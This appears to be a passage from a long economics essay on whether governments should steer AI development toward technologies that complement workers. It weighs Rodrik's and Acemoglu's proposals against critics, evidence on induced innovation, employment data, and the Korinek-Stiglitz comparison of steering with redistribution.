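Not everyone accepts these figures. The Congressional Budget Office had calculated higher tax rates on capital, partly because it left out temporary deductions that might have expired but didn't. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, said a companion report by the same economists compared labor and machinery taxes incorrectly, and argued that taxing machinery more would hold back wages (ITIF 2020). Acemoglu and colleagues' own literature review includes some evidence on ITIF's side. When the government let firms deduct equipment faster, employment rose by 2 percent in heavily exposed counties compared with counties that were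 not, though wages stayed the same.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital. Switching to them would raise employment by 4 percent and reduce the range of automated tasks by about as much. Welfare would rise by the equivalent of only 0.38 percent of consumption, because people who work more have less free time.

If Congress would not change the existing rates, their second choice is a tax of about 10 percent on automation alone, which would raise employment by 1.1 percent. Firms would then automate a task only when doing so cut costs by more than about 10 percent. They prefer this to a higher tax on all equipment, which would also tax machines used for jobs that machines ought to do. But tax inspectors would have to distinguish machines that replace workers from those that replace older machines, and many new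 machines do some of both.

### Do inventors respond?

All of this assumes that people change what they invent when incentives change. The best evidence comes from energy, medicine and machinery.

David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) followed American patents in 11 energy technologies between 1970 and 1994, a period that included two oil shocks. A 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually raised these technologies' share of patents by about 3.5 percent, and more than half the effect came within five years. In medicine, Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found that drug companies developed more new drugs for the age groups that were growing, as the market-size effect predicts.

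*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), by Philippe Aghion and four coauthors, uses patents from 80 countries to study how car makers respond to fuel prices. Because fuel prices differ between countries and car makers sell in different markets, the researchers could compare companies facing different prices in the same year. Where fuel cost 10 percent more, companies filed about 10 percent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and about 6 percent fewer on combustion engines. Companies also tended to stay with the kind of technology they had worked on before. If AI developers behave the same way, redirecting them will get harder the longer a government waits.

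Two of those coauthors, David Hémous and Antoine Dechezleprêtre, later applied the method to wages with Morten Olsen and Carlo Zanella. Automation patents are harder to identify than electric-car patents, so the four searched European patents for words such as "robot" and "numerical control," found the technical categories where these words were common, and counted every machinery patent in those categories as automation.

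In *Induced Automation Innovation* (2024), Hémous, Olsen and colleagues then studied 3,236 companies between 1997 and 2011. Most automation companies make equipment for other firms, so the wages their customers pay matter to them. The researchers estimated those wages from data on 41 countries, giving more weight to countries where a company had previously patented. When low-skilled workers' wages rose by 1 percent, automation patents rose by 2 to 5 percent two years later. The same companies' other machinery patents did not change.

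Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 provided a further test. They lowered labor costs, particularly for low-skilled workers, and foreign companies that depended more on the German market then produced fewer automation inventions than those that depended on it less.

These results support Hicks, but they give less support to the argument about taxes. Higher wages for skilled workers reduced automation patents by about as much as higher low-skilled wages increased them, presumably because customers need engineers and technicians to run the new machines. If all wages rise by the same percentage, the two effects roughly cancel. Cutting taxes on all labor might therefore do little to change what people invent, even if it changes which existing machines firms buy. A tax cut aimed at low-paid workers should have a larger effect on invention.

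They also reveal a conflict within Rodrik's program. Raising the minimum wage improves bad jobs, but Hémous and colleagues found that it also encouraged automation inventions. Acemoglu (2023), in *Technology and inequality in the past and the future*, accepts this. He argues that minimum wages and collective bargaining helped workers after the Second World War because inventors were also creating new tasks. Without those tasks, he argues, these policies would have given firms one more reason to automate. On this view, a government that wants good jobs has to influence technology as well as wages.

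These studies are only indirect evidence about AI. The data on automation end in 2011 and cover only machinery, which mostly replaced low-skilled workers and complemented skilled ones. AI, however, can do some of the work of Rodrik's own research assistants. High wages for professionals may therefore encourage the development of AI that replaces them, the opposite of what happened with machinery. *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, the University of Zurich's press release for the study, calls for research on this question.

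Discouraging one kind of invention also doesn't necessarily produce another. Fuel prices moved car companies from combustion engines to electric ones. Cheaper low-skilled labor reduced automation patents, but other machinery patents did not change, and nobody counted inventions that gave workers new tasks. None of these studies tested an agency like ARPA-W, which would choose projects directly instead of changing prices.

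### Where Rodrik differs

Rodrik has not built a formal model of what directs invention. Rodrik and Stantcheva took their tax argument and the idea of so-so technology from Acemoglu and his coauthors, and credited them. Both groups reject the view that technology is exogenous. Rodrik mainly adds a different reason to intervene, a different place to intervene and a different way for governments to work with firms.

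His reason is the good-jobs externality. In Acemoglu and colleagues' main model, a government that sets taxes correctly has no further reason to interfere with automation, because prices then reflect what labor and capital are worth to society. This would hold even if every lost job imposed the same cost on society, since a lower tax on labor could correct for it. But Rodrik's externality comes from good jobs in particular. A general tax cut makes both a skilled machinist and a warehouse picker with no prospects cheaper to employ, so it cannot favor the machinist's job. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a similar exception in a footnote, where they write that limiting automation may be worthwhile even with the best taxes when problems in the labor market affect some tasks more than others. Rodrik's argument would be stronger if someone measured how much the externality varies from job to job.

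Rodrik also worries more about services. The tax code can favor automation only where there is a machine to buy, and no machine yet bathes or dresses frail patients at home. So taxing labor and equipment equally would do little for the aides who do this work.

The other difference concerns what governments know. Acemoglu and colleagues can recommend an automation tax as precise as 10.15 percent because their model contains everything a tax authority would need to know. Rodrik and Stantcheva assume that nobody knows this much in advance, so they propose targets that officials and firms revise together, much as regulators already do in food safety and civil aviation. This approach is more realistic about innovation, but it gives firms more chances to talk officials into easy targets, whereas a tax rate is harder to negotiate.

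Acemoglu also considers causes other than prices. In a 2019 Project Syndicate column, he and Restrepo blamed the "wrong kind of AI" partly on a few large technology companies that regard removing fallible humans from production as a goal in itself. Acemoglu and Johnson criticize the industry's ambition to match human abilities across the board, which they think leads developers to copy what people can do instead of helping them do more. Their remedies include equal tax rates on labor and equipment, but also a tax on digital advertising, a say for workers in how AI develops, and public research money for tools that complement human expertise. The research funding closely resembles ARPA-W, and Acemoglu returned to the idea in his 2026 proposal with Autor and Johnson for pro-worker AI.

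In his 2023 lecture, Acemoglu traced the turn toward automation around 1980 to taxes, weaker unions, and less public funding for open-ended research. Rodrik could have given much the same account. They differ more on what a government should do first. Acemoglu would start with the incentives of companies that build AI, while Rodrik would start with a care agency or a local employer and ask what its workers could do with better tools.

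## The case against steering AI, and the evidence on the disputed points

The dispute over steering now centers on a plan for "pro-worker AI" that MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson wrote for the Hamilton Project, which had also published Rodrik's ARPA-W proposal. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Rodrik cited the plan soon afterward in his March column on care work.

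They define expertise as know-how for particular tasks, which earns good pay only if it is both useful and scarce. American air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both jobs prevent collisions, but controllers need years of training and crossing guards only one to three days.

The economists imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives an untrained person step-by-step instructions, so airlines can stop paying for a mechanic's training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults and does their paperwork, but it also lets novices compete with veterans. The third trains aircraft mechanics to repair spacecraft, and almost nobody loses work because that field has too few experts.

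They sort technology into five kinds, and only the creation of new tasks always passes their test.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Automates tasks | Cable-installing robot | Down | No |
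| Lets new people do experts' tasks ("expertise-leveling") | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Ambiguous |
| Creates new tasks | Ethernet and fiber optics | Up | Yes |

Even new tasks don't guarantee good pay. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, but the work paid poorly because it required little expertise.

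AI that helps nurses diagnose patients, which is Rodrik's example, is an expertise-leveling technology. It would help nurses but give physicians more competition, so the three economists would not call it clearly pro-worker. Rodrik would probably accept that tradeoff, since he wants better jobs for people with less education and doesn't particularly want to protect physicians' pay.

*Building pro-worker AI*, a short summary of the plan by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, lists nine policies. Governments would start with health care and education, hire people who understand AI, and fund useful tools through grants and DARPA-style prizes. They would bring taxes on hiring and training people closer to taxes on equipment and software. Antitrust enforcement would make room for companies with different business models. Workers would get a formal say in how AI is used and legal protection against "expertise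 theft." Looser licensing rules would let people with better tools do more, which would remove one obstacle to Rodrik's idea of AI for nurses.

### The critics

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks the definition contradicts itself. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people the same abilities makes it less scarce. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he compares such tools to schools. People who could read did very well when few others could, and universal education took that advantage away, but nobody concludes that education is bad for workers. This is a good objection to judging technology by the value of expertise, but a weaker one to Rodrik, who judges technology by whether it creates good jobs for people who lack them.

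Gans also wants advocates of steering to start by identifying a market failure. Fossil fuels were a clear case because their price left out the damage from pollution. He cannot see what the market for AI is mispricing, and he thinks the authors would have wanted most of the nine policies anyway. Rodrik has an answer in the good-jobs externality, which is a cost that employers don't pay. But that is a reason to protect good jobs in general, and it gives little guidance on which AI to fund.

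*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds historical examples to Gans's argument. ATMs made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis, and GPS made ride-hailing and delivery apps possible. If officials had judged these inventions by the jobs they first threatened, they might have discouraged all of them. However, American banks later cut many teller jobs, once customers could bank by phone.

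In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) asks who would steer AI. The statement, which many economists signed in July, called for steering AI "in a direction that complements humans." Smith expects that a panel of experts choosing between lines of research would reward and punish inventors more or less at random. Acemoglu has since argued, in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, a collection of their posts from October, that democratic institutions should decide the direction of a technology this important. This answers Smith's question only in part, because elected officials would still need someone to predict what a given invention will do.

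In the same exchange, Acemoglu proposed keeping AI within safe domains, and Gans replied that this would stop most people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. Gans would rather deal with problems as they appear. His objection applies more to the restraint Rodrik called for in 2026 than to ARPA-W, which would fund more experiments without forbidding any. Gans comes close to Rodrik's view when he writes that a person always chooses the objective an AI system learns to pursue, and that the labs are imposing their choices on everyone else.

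The angriest dispute began on August 17, when The Economist published "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing." The article is mostly about Acemoglu's reputation and his older research on institutions. Ozturk's defense of Acemoglu, *The Economist versus Acemoglu*, reports that the magazine treated pro-worker AI as attractive but self-evident. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) adds that the magazine called his approach pessimistic and unspecific.

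The article's most relevant charge concerns Acemoglu's 2024 forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital) by less than 0.53 percent over ten years. He has since conceded that he missed "agentic AI," systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*. The size of the gain matters for steering because a country gives up little by discouraging automation that barely raises productivity, but it could lose a lot by discouraging the wrong system if AI raises productivity a great deal.

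Acemoglu called The Economist's article a "hit piece," and the magazine published his reply that week. Yıldız (2026), in *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt*, quotes him telling the editors that if this was their best answer to 33 years of work, their critique was the unconvincing one. A Project Syndicate commentary reprinted in the Dhaka Courier argues that the real disagreement is over whether AI policy should accommodate the companies building AI or give workers and the public more power over what those companies build.

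In a separate post on the controversy, Smith accuses Acemoglu of inconsistency. A 2026 paper by Acemoglu, Autor and two coauthors finds that wages grew faster in places with lower birth rates, and attributes this to firms adopting labor-saving technology when young workers became scarce. Smith asks how automation can raise wages there and lower them everywhere else. The two claims could both be true, because a machine that fills a vacancy displaces nobody. If they are, whether automation harms workers depends on how scarce workers are as well as on the technology, which makes it harder for officials to decide which technologies to encourage.

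All these critics were writing about Acemoglu. Rodrik's argument does not depend on the 0.53 percent forecast or the definition of expertise, but he shares the premise that governments can usefully influence what people invent. The doubts about prediction therefore apply equally to him.

### Predicting which AI will help workers

Ajay Agrawal, Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's task can open up work to others. London's taxi drivers spend years memorizing the city's streets. Navigation software automated that knowledge, so almost anyone with a driver's license could do similar work. This hurt experienced cab drivers but helped people who needed a job. If they are right, policymakers cannot simply tell inventors to help workers instead of automating tasks, because many inventions do both.

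Experts also have a poor record of predicting these effects. Smith points out that James Watt, in 1765, could not have foreseen most uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that radiologists would soon be obsolete, but their hiring and salaries then boomed. Acemoglu and colleagues are themselves unsure about one of their favorite examples, an AI tool that helps teachers adapt lessons to each student. They write only that schools might want to hire more teachers. Gans replies that the tool might equally let people with less training teach.

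Rodrik responds that targets should stay provisional. This is convincing for decisions about how employers use a tool, because a home-care agency, for example, can find out within a year or two whether its aides are earning more and staying longer. It is less convincing for new inventions. A quarterly review can show whether a cash machine works, but not whether banks will open more branches in response ten years later.

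Acemoglu has also moved toward learning from trials. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) reports on an October essay in which he wants to create corporate demand for pro-worker tools and "generate demonstration effects that prove the approach works." A demonstration in one hospital would give officials better evidence than a forecast, though it could still mislead them about the effects of every hospital buying the tool.

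Some forms of steering don't require a forecast. If the tax code favors machines over people, Congress can reduce that advantage without knowing which machines will be harmful. Choosing between research proposals requires much more foresight, and the choice is harder when a proposal is for a general-purpose AI model than when it is for a device that aides use in patients' homes.

### Whether improving AI will still need people

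Even if officials could identify AI that complements workers today, the same AI might replace those workers after a few more years of progress. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will usually be better at assisting workers than replacing them. A tool that works alone, such as a spreadsheet, must be nearly flawless, but an assistant can make mistakes and still be useful if the person using it has the expertise to catch them.

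The best-known evidence for this view comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during text chats with customers. The gradual introduction let them compare agents who had the assistant with agents who did not have it yet. Agents who used it resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

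These results support Rodrik's April suggestion that AI may help less-skilled workers most. But the study measured how much each agent got done, not how many agents companies would eventually employ. If each agent solves 15 percent more problems per hour, a company with the same number of customers could manage with 13 percent fewer agents. The assistant also used a model from the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. It could suggest replies, but current systems can handle many support conversations from start to finish.

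Payroll records are less encouraging for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used data from the payroll company ADP. In the August version, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes affecting each firm as a whole. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

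That last result supports the distinction Rodrik and Acemoglu rely on, but the researchers drew it from how people were already using AI, and an agency funding an invention would not have that information. The decline for young workers is also a problem for the idea of AI as an assistant to experts. If companies stop hiring beginners, fewer people will gain the experience needed to catch the AI's mistakes.

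In July 2026, Smith found no widespread job losses across the economy. Employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT, and the rate for young college graduates had barely changed. He also cites a study in which companies that adopted AI hired more than others in their industry, though growing companies may be more likely to adopt it. These figures don't contradict the Stanford results, because a young programmer who takes a restaurant job still counts as employed, even if she has lost the kind of career that Rodrik would call a good job.

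AI's ability to work alone has improved much faster than any of these employment figures has changed. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects, such as animation, architecture and game development, and counted how often the results were at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

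A client who relied on the best of these models would still get unacceptable work more than half the time, so people are needed to check it and redo the failures. But models failed far more often a year earlier, so the argument that AI is too unreliable to work alone is getting weaker, at least for work done on a computer. If ARPA-W funded a tool to help junior designers, the tool might be able to replace them before the project was finished.

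The index doesn't cover physical work, or projects that depend on talking with a client or working in a team. It also tests AI working alone, so it can't show how much more a freelancer could earn by using the same model. The home-care aides Rodrik writes about spend much of their day washing, feeding and lifting people. AI will probably complement workers for longer in their job than in graphic design, so his recent focus on care makes sense.

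### Steering or redistribution

If AI makes a country richer but lowers wages, the government could let companies invent whatever is most profitable and then share out the gains. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz compare this approach with steering in *Steering Technological Progress*. They propose valuing an innovation by what it does to workers' incomes as well as by what it adds to output. A simplified version of their rule is:

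ΔW = ΔY + (λ − 1) · ΔI

ΔW is the innovation's value to society, ΔY is the change in total output, and ΔI is the change in workers' income. λ is how much society values an extra dollar for workers compared with an extra dollar for company owners. If λ is 1, only output matters. If workers are poorer than owners, λ is usually above 1, and an innovation that adds less to output but more to workers' income can be worth more to society.

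| Invented figures, in millions | Invention A | Invention B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total output | +$100 | +$80 |
| Change in workers' income | −$50 | +$40 |
| Change in owners' income | +$150 | +$40 |
| Value to society if λ = 1 | $100 | $80 |
| Value to society if λ = 1.5 | $75 | $100 |

Redistribution can reverse this ranking again. Suppose the government chooses A and transfers $90 million from owners to workers. Workers end up $40 million ahead, the same as with B, and owners end up $60 million ahead instead of $40 million. No one is worse off than with B, so there is no reason to steer. But taxes and benefits have costs, partly because they change how much people work and invest. If owners lose $1.30 for every dollar that reaches workers, the transfer costs them $117 million and leaves them $33 million ahead, so B is the better choice. In this example, steering is better if owners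 lose more than about $1.22 for every dollar that reaches workers.

Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is worth more where the safety net works badly. Poor countries tend to have the weakest safety nets, so steering should be worth more to them, but Rodrik argued in 2018 that they mostly import technology designed in rich countries.

Korinek and Stiglitz also find that the case for steering first strengthens and then weakens as technology makes labor less valuable. At first, falling wages make each extra dollar more important to workers. Eventually, wages become such a small part of the economy that raising them accomplishes little. If wages were 5 percent of national income, a 10 percent raise for everyone would shift only half a percent of national income to workers. Past some point, the government should redistribute more and steer less. They suggest that innovation should then focus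 on improving people's lives directly instead of making their work more productive.

Nobody has shown that the United States is near that point, and the employment figures suggest it isn't. The Remote Labor Index is still a reason to plan for it. Rodrik's 2015 proposal for a citizens' dividend would suit such an economy better than ARPA-W would.

Rodrik's main answer is that money cannot replace everything a good job provides. A monthly check would reduce whatever part of the social damage he attributes to lost jobs comes from lost income. It would do much less about any damage that comes from losing the work itself, including its routine and standing in the community. His case for preferring steering to redistribution depends heavily on how much of the damage comes from losing the work.

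### If one country steers alone

A government that steers AI also has to consider what other countries will do. AI companies could move their research to countries with fewer requirements, and foreign rivals could sell the labor-replacing systems that domestic companies were discouraged from building. According to the Dhaka Courier commentary, The Economist warned in July 2026 that America should not "imprison frontier AI."

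How serious this problem is depends on the policy. Restrictions on developing AI give companies a reason to leave, whereas grants from an agency like ARPA-W encourage them to stay. Policies that affect buyers can also influence inventors abroad. Germany's Hartz reforms, for example, discouraged automation inventions by foreign companies that sold there. If a large public health system paid only for AI that nurses could use and question, foreign developers would have to meet that requirement to sell to it.

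A large market such as the EU, where Rodrik and Stantcheva suggested experimenting, would have much more effect on what people invent than a small country acting alone. A small country could still influence how its own employers use those inventions.

Steering is hardest in industries that compete internationally. A factory that keeps workers while its foreign competitors automate may lose its customers and have to cut the jobs anyway. A home-care agency in Ohio doesn't have to match the costs of one in Shenzhen, so Rodrik's shift in focus from factories to services also makes his policies less vulnerable to foreign competition.
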